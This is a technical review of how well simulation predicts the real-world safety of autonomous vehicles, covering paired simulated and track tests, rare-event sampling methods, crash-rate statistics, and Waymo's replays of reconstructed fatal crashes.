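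Few developers can afford 200 track tests. Suppose this developer repeats all 30 simulated failures but only 34 of the passes, chosen at random, and finds two real failures among the 34. Both rates are still easy to estimate, because each comes from a single row of the table. But unless the developer scales the second row back up to 170, the simulator will seem to have missed only 2 of 20 real failures, or 10%. And if the developer doesn't choose the passes at random but repeats only those the simulated car passed easily, the estimated false confidence rate will probably be too low.

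To show with 95% confidence that the false confidence rate is below 1%, the developer needs to repeat 299 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track, and the vehicle needs to pass every one.

### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical tests using a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started across its path, hesitated partway and then walked on.

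They wrote the scenario in Scenic and varied three settings: how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. Before subtracting half the pedestrian's width, this leaves only 0.4 metres in front of the bumper but 1.55 metres at the side, because the car is longer than it is wide.

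The track was GoMentum Station in California, and the LGSVL simulator used a virtual copy of it built from lidar scans and photographs. VerifAI drew 1,294 combinations of settings at random, and 2% of them led to violations of the requirement. The researchers plotted the results and picked seven test cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed with settings close to those of failing cases (M1 to M3), and two had passed with only passing cases nearby (S1 and S2). They left out another group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian waited a long time before starting, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

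On the track, a motor and pulley pulled a low platform across the road, carrying a jointed dummy designed to look like a person to the car's sensors. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 299 runs of this one scenario would take about six working days.

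| Test case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
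| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs that repeated simulated failures, five were unsafe (62.5%), including the first run of F1, which ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs that repeated simulated passes, 14 were safe (93.3%). The false alarm rate was therefore 37.5% and the false confidence rate 6.7%. The two percentages in the paper's summary are shares of runs, although the summary presents them as shares of test cases. Both test cases that failed in simulation produced a mix of safe and unsafe runs on the track.

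The samples are also very small. If the runs were independent, one unsafe run in 15 would be compatible with an underlying false confidence rate from 0.2% to 32%. Repeats of the same test case aren't really independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

In simulation, the car in M3 stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, 3.35 metres more than required, but in one track run the distance fell to 1.94 metres, below the required 2.5. A rule requiring three extra metres in simulation would have accepted M3 and rejected S1, one of the supposedly comfortable passes, because S1 had a smaller simulated margin. In this case, the failures at nearby settings were a better warning than the test's own robustness value.

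About 26 of the 1,294 combinations, or 2%, failed in simulation. If 62.5% of those were unsafe on the track, there would be about 16 real failures. A false confidence rate of only 1% among the 1,268 combinations that passed would add about 13 that the simulation missed. The five safe runs of S1 and S2 can't rule out that rate, since a car that fails one run in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

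### Why the track gave different results

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data from the six unsafe track runs to find likely causes. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, including the unsafe run of M3, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

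These faults in the driving software don't explain why the simulator returned a pass for M3, or why three physical runs of scenarios that failed in simulation were safe. The researchers list several possible reasons for the mismatches: a different starting position because of GPS error, the hand-triggered dummy, an incomplete model of the car's motion, sparser lidar data in the simulator, and a different computer running Apollo. Any of these could have changed the result, because when a planner switches between two plans, a small difference in timing may decide which one it is following at the critical moment.

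To remove the trigger error, Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian dummy's actual timing from four track runs and used it to simulate each run five more times. On a measure where a constant error of one metre scores 1, the real and simulated paths of the car differed by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, while the five simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model driving slightly uphill. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. However, they compared only the paths. Comparing the verdicts from the new simulations with those from the track would have been more useful, because it would show how many of the disagreements came from the dummy's timing.

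Track results also vary between runs, so a single run is an imperfect reference. In M2, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs that were meant to be identical. A simulator that exactly reproduced one of those runs would still not match the other four, so a fair comparison needs several runs both in simulation and on the track.

### A model car and its virtual twin

Track tests of this kind are expensive, so many researchers use model cars. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used the one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car on its 11-metre track in *Mind the Gap* (2022), which is unrelated to the motorway study of the same name. They rebuilt the track in the car's simulator from a high-resolution photograph and matched the virtual camera's settings to those of the real camera.

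Three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) first drove 50 normal laps in each environment without leaving the track. Their steering angles had similar distributions in both, but the physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its course more often, which an offline comparison of steering angles would not have shown.

The researchers then corrupted the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, for a total of 285 pairs of laps across the three networks. A lap counted as passed if the car never left the track.

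| Corruption | Laps in each environment | Passed in simulation | Passed by the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The paper reports that corruptions cause more failures in reality than in simulation. The physical car had 79 passes and the simulated car had 88, but the whole difference comes from blur and from changes in brightness and contrast. With the other corruptions, the physical car did slightly better. One possible explanation is that real camera images are already a little blurred and unevenly lit, so adding more blur or lighting changes does more damage.

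Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual laps. The paper follows up 86 simulated passes, and 25 of them failed on the physical car, a false confidence rate of 29%. By subtraction, about 18 of the roughly 200 simulated failures were passes on the physical car, a false alarm rate of about 9%. (The paper's tables differ by a couple of laps, so these figures are approximate.)

The pattern is the reverse of the one at GoMentum Station, where false alarms were common and false confidence was rare. Both rates depend on how hard the scenarios are, so a rate measured on one set of tests does not carry over to an easier or harder set. The physical model car failed 72% of its corrupted laps, so even random predictions of failure would mostly have been right. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that one simulator is cautious and the other too lenient.

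The paper reports that nearly 60% of the results transferred from simulation to reality. This counts only pairs of simulated and real laps with exactly the same severity score, which depends on where the car first left the track and whether it got back on. The simulated and real laps had the same pass or fail result for about 85% of the corrupted laps.

The tests also included adversarial examples, which are images with pixel changes calculated to push the steering to one side. Their effect was less severe on the physical car than on the virtual one in 16 of 36 pairs, and never more severe. Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 attacked laps in simulation and none on the real track. Developers who used only the simulator might have spent time defending against attacks that barely affected the physical car.

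However, Stocco and his co-authors departed from the paired design by training one copy of each network on simulated laps and another on real laps, then testing each copy in the environment it was trained in. The two copies had the same architecture but different parameters, so some of the disagreements may come from the training rather than the simulator.

One result could save a good deal of testing time. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by running it several times on the same image with different parts randomly switched off and checking how much the steering angle varied. They then asked what would have happened if they had repeated only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty. Those 42 laps included 21 of the 25 hidden failures. Among the 44 laps they would have skipped, the false confidence rate was 9% instead of 29%. (The paper puts the saving at almost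 13 hours, but 44 laps at its own figure of five minutes each come to less than four.)

### Does a model car stand for a full-size one?

A model car has a real camera, real motors and real delays, which a simulator may leave out, but its tyres and mass are unlike those of a full-size car. At the model car's top speed of 1.4 m/s, a bend with a radius of one metre requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². A full-size car on a bend sixteen times as large has the same lateral acceleration at 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. Tests with the model car at this speed therefore provide little evidence of how a full-size car behaves near the limit of its grip.

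Delays, however, matter more on the small car. In a tenth of a second it travels 14 centimetres, more than a quarter of the width of its 52-centimetre track. The full-size car at 20 km/h would travel 56 centimetres on a track more than eight metres wide, or about 7% of the width. If a simulator leaves out the delay, its results will differ more from the model car's than from the full-size car's.

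The paper acknowledges that its results may only partly apply to other vehicles, and cites earlier work in which small cars kept important features of the environment that full-size cars experience. That argument seems reasonable for camera noise and changing light, but it is weak for emergency braking, where nothing substitutes well for a full-size car. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a large one.

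### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

Vehicle-in-the-loop tests can help to find out which part of a simulator causes a disagreement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving software in four arrangements, again with a Donkey Car:

- In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data are virtual.
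- In the vehicle-in-the-loop arrangement, the real car drives on a real track, but the software receives only simulated sensor data. A motion-capture system tracks the car so that the simulator can render the view from its position.
- In mixed reality, the real car uses its own camera and depth sensor, and the program inserts virtual obstacles into the data.
- In the physical test, the car and the obstacles are all real.

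They tested both an end-to-end network they had trained on real images and a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| Driving system and scene | Physical | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
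| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end network, the simulator showed failures on the hard obstacles that did not occur with the physical vehicle, and missed failures that did occur in the unfamiliar room. It would therefore be a mistake to compensate by making all the simulated tests stricter or more lenient.

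The false alarms persisted with a real car in the loop. The end-to-end network still failed all five runs on the hard obstacles when it received simulated images, so the images caused the failures, not the virtual car's motion. When the modular system's planner received the obstacles' true positions instead of those from the sensor, the system passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight with the physical car, so the four physical failures had come from perception.

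This happened even though the virtual car moved quite differently from the real one. Given the same commands, it turned left with a radius 45% too small and travelled 30% too far in a straight line. In closed loop, the controller evidently corrected enough of these errors to keep the verdict the same. Comparing only the two vehicles' motion would therefore have led a tester to repair the wrong part of the simulator first.

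Two kinds of test can produce the same number of failures even when the vehicle behaves differently. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the modular system failed twice, as it did in the physical car, but it hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place. The mixed-reality failures matched the physical ones more closely, with collisions at the same obstacle.

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the physical test in all six rows, which makes it the best of the three substitutes in this experiment. But six rows of three to eight runs are limited evidence. The virtual objects were also stationary, and a walking person is probably harder to insert convincingly. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco note that their simulator's graphics are not fully realistic, which may have made the disagreements larger. They expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial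 simulators, but did not test either.

### A company's claim of 99.7%

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, has made the best-known recent claim about full-size vehicles. It recreates real drives in its simulator, matching the other road users, the weather and the road conditions, and measures how far the truck's simulated path differs from its real one. Waabi says its simulator is 99.7% realistic on average. *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, published by Transport Topics, reports that the company considers this accurate enough to prove its trucks are safe without driving them for miles on real roads.

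The score measures behaviour rather than appearance, but Waabi both chose the metric and measured the score itself. The University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* describes the score as "by its own metric".

An average of path differences also can't replace a table of verdicts. In an invented example, a simulator is scored from 0 to 100% on how well it reproduces each of 1,000 drives. If it reproduces 997 perfectly and gets the other three completely wrong, its average is 99.7%, but it could miss three crashes. A simulator that is slightly wrong on every drive can have the same average and may never change a verdict.

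If the company recreates drives from normal operation, the real truck will have driven safely in nearly all of them. These drives can reveal false alarms, but they will rarely reveal false confidence, which can appear only where the real truck fails. Testing for false confidence requires difficult scenarios on a closed track, including some that the truck fails.

In the GoMentum runs, even a real car did not repeat its behaviour exactly. This suggests that Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, set too strict a standard when she told Tech Brew (2025) that a truck with the same software should perform exactly the same manoeuvre in simulation and in reality. A fairer standard would be that simulated and real runs differ no more than two real runs do.

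Waabi also tests a real truck in mixed reality. As the truck drives on a closed track, Waabi changes the data from its lidar and cameras so that the onboard software reacts to vehicles and people that are not there. FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety* quotes Urtasun as saying that this allows tests of unavoidable accidents and other situations that would be impossible to stage safely. The approach looks promising because mixed reality reproduced the physical failures in the model-car tests. To confirm it for trucks, Waabi could repeat some of its mixed-reality tests with a dummy or an inflatable car and publish both results for each test.

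### What 235 studies measured

The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how rarely researchers publish paired simulated and physical tests. It covers peer-reviewed work from 2018 to May 2026, so it excludes company claims like Waabi's. In 179 (76%) of its 235 studies, researchers try to reduce the reality gap, and in the other 56 they only measure it. Full-size vehicles are used in 76 studies, on-road vehicle-in-the-loop testing in 28, and mixed reality in 21.

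Researchers commonly compare simulation with reality, and 132 studies did so directly or in matched conditions. They compared sensor data or detections in 107 studies, the vehicle's speed or path in 96, and its dynamics in 37. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes. Most of those count collisions, and just eight give a pass/fail or disengagement rate (a disengagement is when the driving system hands over control or a person takes it).

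Of the 61 studies that use more than one of these four families of measures, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against treating those last three as the strongest evidence. A study can report that the simulated images are too bright, that the car brakes late and that it crashes more often, without showing that the brightness caused the late braking or that the late braking caused the crashes. Their data do not show how many studies established such a connection.

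To establish whether a difference between the simulator and the physical vehicle changes a test's verdict, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, as the model-car experiment did when it replaced the sensor's output with the true obstacle positions. The answer can differ between scenarios. In the earlier example of an emergency stop from 50 km/h, the simulated car stopped 0.7 metres short of a pedestrian who was 13 metres ahead. If the simulator left out a brake delay longer than 0.05 seconds, the physical car would hit the pedestrian. With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the delay would have to exceed half a second to change the verdict.

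Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that include the full table of passes and failures and separate routine scenarios from those that narrowly pass or fail. Few existing studies can contribute, because 188 of the 235 (80%) report no publicly available code, data or other test material.

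## Estimating crash rates from simulation

A crash rate depends on how the car handles each scenario and how often that scenario occurs in traffic. Ordinary road driving provides data on both at once, but very slowly.

### 275 million miles without a death

If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nF). After n miles without a death, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of F that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, this leaves

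F ≤ 3 / n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. If one person died, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

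Driving without a death only shows that the fatality rate is below a limit. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, the same fleet of a hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that it matches those rates, the fleet would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

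These calculations assume that nothing was known about the car before it drove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that developers take many precautions first, so road miles should be judged by how much they add to the developers' existing confidence. If a car's death rate per mile must be either half or five times that of human drivers, 50 million miles without a death would raise a developer's confidence in the lower rate from 90% to 99%, or from 50% to 92%. Some of that initial confidence comes from simulation, so an overoptimistic simulator would also leave developers too confident after road testing.

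### From a search to a probability

The share of runs in a search that end in a crash, such as 67 of 195 covering-array runs in the 2019 Sim-ATAV experiment, is not a crash rate, because the search doesn't test situations in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) make the same objection to falsification in general in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*.

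The direct remedy is to draw scenarios at random with their natural frequencies and count the crashes, a method called naive Monte Carlo. It is expensive for rare events. If p is the crash probability per run and ε the desired relative standard error, the tester needs about

N = 1 / (p · ε²)

runs. With a crash in one run out of a million and a standard error of 10%, that is 100 million runs.

Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that contains more dangerous ones than real traffic does, then gives each crash a weight to correct for this:

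estimated crash rate = (1/N) · sum of p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) over all runs i that crash

Here p₀(x) is how often scenario x occurs in traffic and q(x) is how often the tester draws it.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 encounters a pedestrian steps out very late, and that the car hits 20% of these pedestrians and no others. The true crash rate is 0.0002 per encounter. With 1,000 naive runs, the tester has an 82% chance of seeing no crash at all. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 runs late step-outs, about 100 of them will end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Naive sampling would need about 555,000 runs to be as precise.

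The method can go wrong if the tester misjudges where the danger is. Suppose the car also hits one in 10,000 of the pedestrians who step out in good time, because of a quirk in its detector. Such encounters are so common that this adds another 0.0001 to the true rate. The 500 runs with ordinary pedestrians will usually contain no such crash, and the estimate will be too low. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 means it adds 0.002 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the other crashes combined. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single repetition can be far off.

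### Learning which scenarios to draw

With hundreds of settings, nobody can choose a good q by hand. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns q in rounds. In each round, the program draws scenarios, runs them and shifts q towards the most dangerous 1% or so.

The simulated scene was a stretch of the I-80 motorway in California with the ego vehicle and five agent vehicles. The agent vehicles used neural networks trained on public recordings of traffic on that road. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold. One driving network used virtual lidar, and an end-to-end network used both lidar and rendered camera images. In runs drawn from the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

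The researchers report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling. For the lidar network at the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.9 dangerous events per 100,000, against 2.0 ± 1.4 with naive sampling. But this comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations used to learn q. Naive sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.5, so learning q was not worthwhile in this case. It looks worthwhile for the camera network, which needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations before the 50,000 runs used for the estimate.

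### A commercial driving system in CARLA

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that the company Comma AI sells for use on motorways. They used a technique called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of commoner ones:

P(f < γ) = P(f < L₁) · P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) · … · P(f < γ | f < Lₖ)

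Here f is the shortest time to collision in a run, γ is the threshold for failure, and L₁, L₂ and so on are intermediate thresholds. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might become four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the program discards the safest runs, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones and changes the copies slightly at random. It accepts or rejects each change so that the scenarios keep their natural relative frequencies. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative network on the failures to produce more of them. Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10 compared with naive sampling, and the two methods together reduced it by a factor of about 100.

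OpenPilot failed in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or one failure per 1,250 miles at 20 metres per second. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the rate includes near misses. This reference rate came from 160,000 naive runs, which would contain only about 16 failures. With so few failures, the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly one failure per 800 miles to one per 2,200 miles.

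The simulation's setup raises larger doubts. CARLA rendered the camera images, but at the time it had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to help detect vehicles. The researchers also left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and the simulator did the final steering and speed control instead of OpenPilot. By then, OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on real roads, and Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. At one failure per 1,250 miles, there would have been more than 8,000 failures. Both figures could be right, because human drivers were supervising and people don't report near misses, but the simulated figure can't serve as a crash rate for OpenPilot's customers.

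The individual failures were more useful. In some runs, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. A developer can act on such a failure without knowing whether it happens every thousand miles or every million.

### Dense reinforcement learning

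Most moments in traffic are uneventful, so a program that learns by trial and error has trouble learning from the few in which its actions matter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of time steps. The program trained on what remained learned to cause crashes, while the same program trained on all the data did not.

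Nearly all the time, agent vehicles drive as recorded drivers do. At selected moments, the program makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. The weight of a run is the product, over all time steps, of each manoeuvre's probability in natural driving divided by the probability with which the program chose it.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the ego vehicle crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives among these trained agents. After weighting, which counted each of these crashes as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average, the rate agreed with the natural-traffic rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million drives. Reducing the uncertainty to 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic (enough for about 30 crashes) but only 91,000 with the trained agents, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

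An earlier way of training the agents gave a crash rate that was too low. The researchers could tell because they had also run 234 million drives in natural traffic. Developers who use such a method to avoid that many runs won't have this check, so it makes sense to test the method first on a deliberately bad driving system that crashes often enough for naive sampling to measure its crash rate.

These simulations left out perception. A scenario consisted of the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of vehicles, so a missed detection could not cause a crash. Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks with virtual traffic, so its sensors had no physical traffic to detect. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. The paper's headline saving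 of up to 100,000 times comes from these track tests.

### Sampling error and model error

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average the trained agents give the same crash rate as the simulated natural traffic. They also make the stronger claim that results in that simulated traffic can represent safety in the real world because the traffic comes from recorded data. That doesn't follow, since the recordings don't determine how the virtual car brakes, and this simulation had no detector to make mistakes.

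Running more simulations reduces sampling error, which comes from the limited number of runs, but not model error, which comes from differences between the simulation and the road. Suppose a car fails in one of 2,000 real encounters but only one of 10,000 simulated ones, because the virtual brakes respond without delay. With 100 simulated failures, naive sampling gives a rate of one in 10,000, plus or minus 20%. With 10,000 failures, it gives the same rate, plus or minus 2%. The extra runs make the estimate look more certain, even though the real rate is five times higher and far outside both ranges.

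The methods described so far in this section address only sampling error. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic rendering or unrealistic human behaviour. One easy precaution is to repeat the estimate with different plausible assumptions, such as friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.8 or brake delays of zero and 0.2 seconds. If the estimated crash rate changes by a factor of three, a confidence interval of plus or minus 10% around any one estimate is misleading.

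### Hidden failures take over

The false alarm and false confidence rates from physical repeats show how model error enters a crash rate. Let s be the share of encounters that fail in simulation, a the false alarm rate and c the false confidence rate. Then

real failure rate = s · (1 − a) + (1 − s) · c

The part before the plus sign is confirmed failures, which happen both in simulation and in reality. The part after it is hidden failures, which the simulator marked as passes. The table uses an invented false alarm rate of 40% and a false confidence rate of 0.1%, far lower than the rates measured in the physical tests described earlier.

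| Fails in simulation | Confirmed failures | Hidden failures | Real failure rate | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.10% | 1.30% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 62% |
| 0.001% | 0.0006% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 99% |

While the car is still bad, simulation finds most of its faults. Once it is good, nearly all the remaining failures are hidden. Between the last two rows, the developers make the car a hundred times better in simulation, but its real failure rate falls by little more than a third. (The false confidence rate would not stay exactly the same as the software changed, but nothing guarantees that it would fall.)

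The tester therefore needs to know c very precisely, and the road-mile problem returns. Suppose a car has one relevant encounter per mile and has to match the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Even if the car never failed in simulation, the tester would have to show that c is below about one in 526,000. By the 3/n rule, that takes 1.6 million physical encounters without a failure, the same as the number of miles calculated earlier. Importance sampling can reduce the number of physical tests too, but only if the tester can guess where the hidden failures are. The simulator is of little help here because it returned a pass for all of them.

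### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Paired runs are more useful if the tester compares measurements instead of verdicts. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a small number of real drives with many simulated ones by a standard statistical method called control variates:

estimate = average of (F − β · G) over n paired drives + average of β · G over k further simulations

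F is a measurement from a real drive, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G is the same measurement from a simulation of that drive. β sets how strongly the simulations influence the result.

In an invented example with β = 1, the closest distance averages 10 metres over 100 real drives. Simulations of those same drives average 10.5 metres, and simulations of 10,000 other drives average 9.9. The simulator overestimates distances by half a metre, but the 0.6-metre difference between its two averages shows that the 100 real drives happened to be easier than usual. The corrected estimate is 10 − 10.5 + 9.9 = 9.4 metres. The simulator's constant error cancels out, so this method, unlike the others in this section, corrects one kind of model error.

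With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · ( 1 − ρ² · k / (k + n) ) · Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated measurements. If k is very large, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and a correlation of 0.5 only 25%.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, used a neural-rendering simulator, so perception was simulated. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulations and ran 781 further simulations, all with the same driving software. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Without the simulations, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. The number of simulations was now the main limit, since the formula gives a 99% reduction with that correlation and unlimited simulations.

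Correlations that high are unusual in robotics. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations made almost no difference. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 and would have made 145 real tests as informative as 200, not counting the 50 used for training. In another experiment, they used offline tests in the role of the simulations and closed-loop simulations in the role of the real tests, and needed about half as many closed-loop runs.

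The method assumes that all the drives are random samples from the traffic the car will face, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect interesting or dangerous drives instead. The method also estimates averages, and an average closest distance of 9.4 metres is of very little use for estimating crash rates, because a car that occasionally hits something can have the same average as one that always keeps 9.4 metres away.

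Counting crashes directly doesn't solve this. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, F is zero every time and can't correlate with anything. Even with enough real drives to observe crashes, simulation may help only a little. In the middle row of the table above, the correlation between simulated and real failures is 0.47, so unlimited simulation would remove only 22% of the variance. Sim2Val seems well suited to measures such as lane keeping and typical following distance, but much less suited to estimating deaths.

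### Where the frequencies come from

Every crash rate in this section depends on p₀, the frequency of each scenario in traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues learned the behaviour of other drivers from recordings, but they themselves chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds. They point out that such recordings can't show how people behave around self-driving cars. Pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop may step out more often than those in the recordings did.

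p₀ is also uncertain because recordings contain few dangerous moments. If 10,000 recorded crossings include no child running into the road, then by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as three per 10,000. If the car hits half of these children, the crash rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.5 per 10,000 crossings. A smooth curve fitted to the recorded walking speeds will give a single estimate for running children, but that estimate depends on the shape of the curve because no running children were recorded.

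Small errors in p₀ can also build up over time. If a dangerous manoeuvre lasts two seconds and the model chooses an action every tenth of a second, the weight is a product of 20 factors. If the model underestimates each natural probability by 10%, the crash gets only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its proper weight.

A tester can correct a scenario's frequency without running any simulations again. If new recordings show that late step-outs occur in one in 200 encounters instead of one in 1,000, the weight of each crash in the earlier example rises from 0.002 to 0.01, and the crash rate rises from 0.0002 to 0.001. Developers could publish a separate crash rate for each type of scenario, so that somebody in a rainy city can combine the rates with local frequencies.

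Reweighting can't account for a hazard that is missing from p₀. If p₀ gives mattresses falling off lorries a probability of zero, the tester can still add a falling mattress to the simulation by hand, but any crash it causes has a weight of zero divided by q, so the crash adds nothing to the estimated rate.

Such hazards need a separate estimate, and a rough one may be enough to show whether they matter. Suppose a car meets something its simulator can't represent once every 100,000 miles, and crashes in 1% of those encounters. That makes 10 crashes per 100 million miles, which is small compared with the human rate of 190. But if one in ten of these crashes killed somebody, there would be one death per 100 million miles, almost as many as human drivers cause in total. Engineers can measure how often the fleet meets such hazards by recording every scene they can't rebuild in the simulator,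 but it is much harder to find out how often the car would crash in them.

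## Evidence from deployed vehicles: reconstructed crashes, fleet records and recalls

A company with driverless cars on the road has two kinds of evidence that a test track can't supply. It can replay real crashes in simulation with its own driving system in place of a human driver, and it can count the crashes its fleet has.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's driving software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where the company ran its driverless taxis. All six authors worked for Waymo.

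Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, of which 72 had adequate records and were suitable for the simulation. An outside engineering firm reconstructed everyone's movements from police reports, photographs and other records. Its engineers did not know who had requested the reconstructions or why, which removes one source of bias.

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish the initiator of a crash, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. They replaced one car at a time with Waymo's. If the real driver was speeding, a Waymo car that keeps to the limit might avoid the crash only because it reaches the intersection two seconds later, when it is empty. The researchers therefore timed each run so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and started it while the other vehicle was still out of sensor range. In these runs, the other driver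 never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. They ran every case five times and counted the worst result.

| Waymo's car replaces | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

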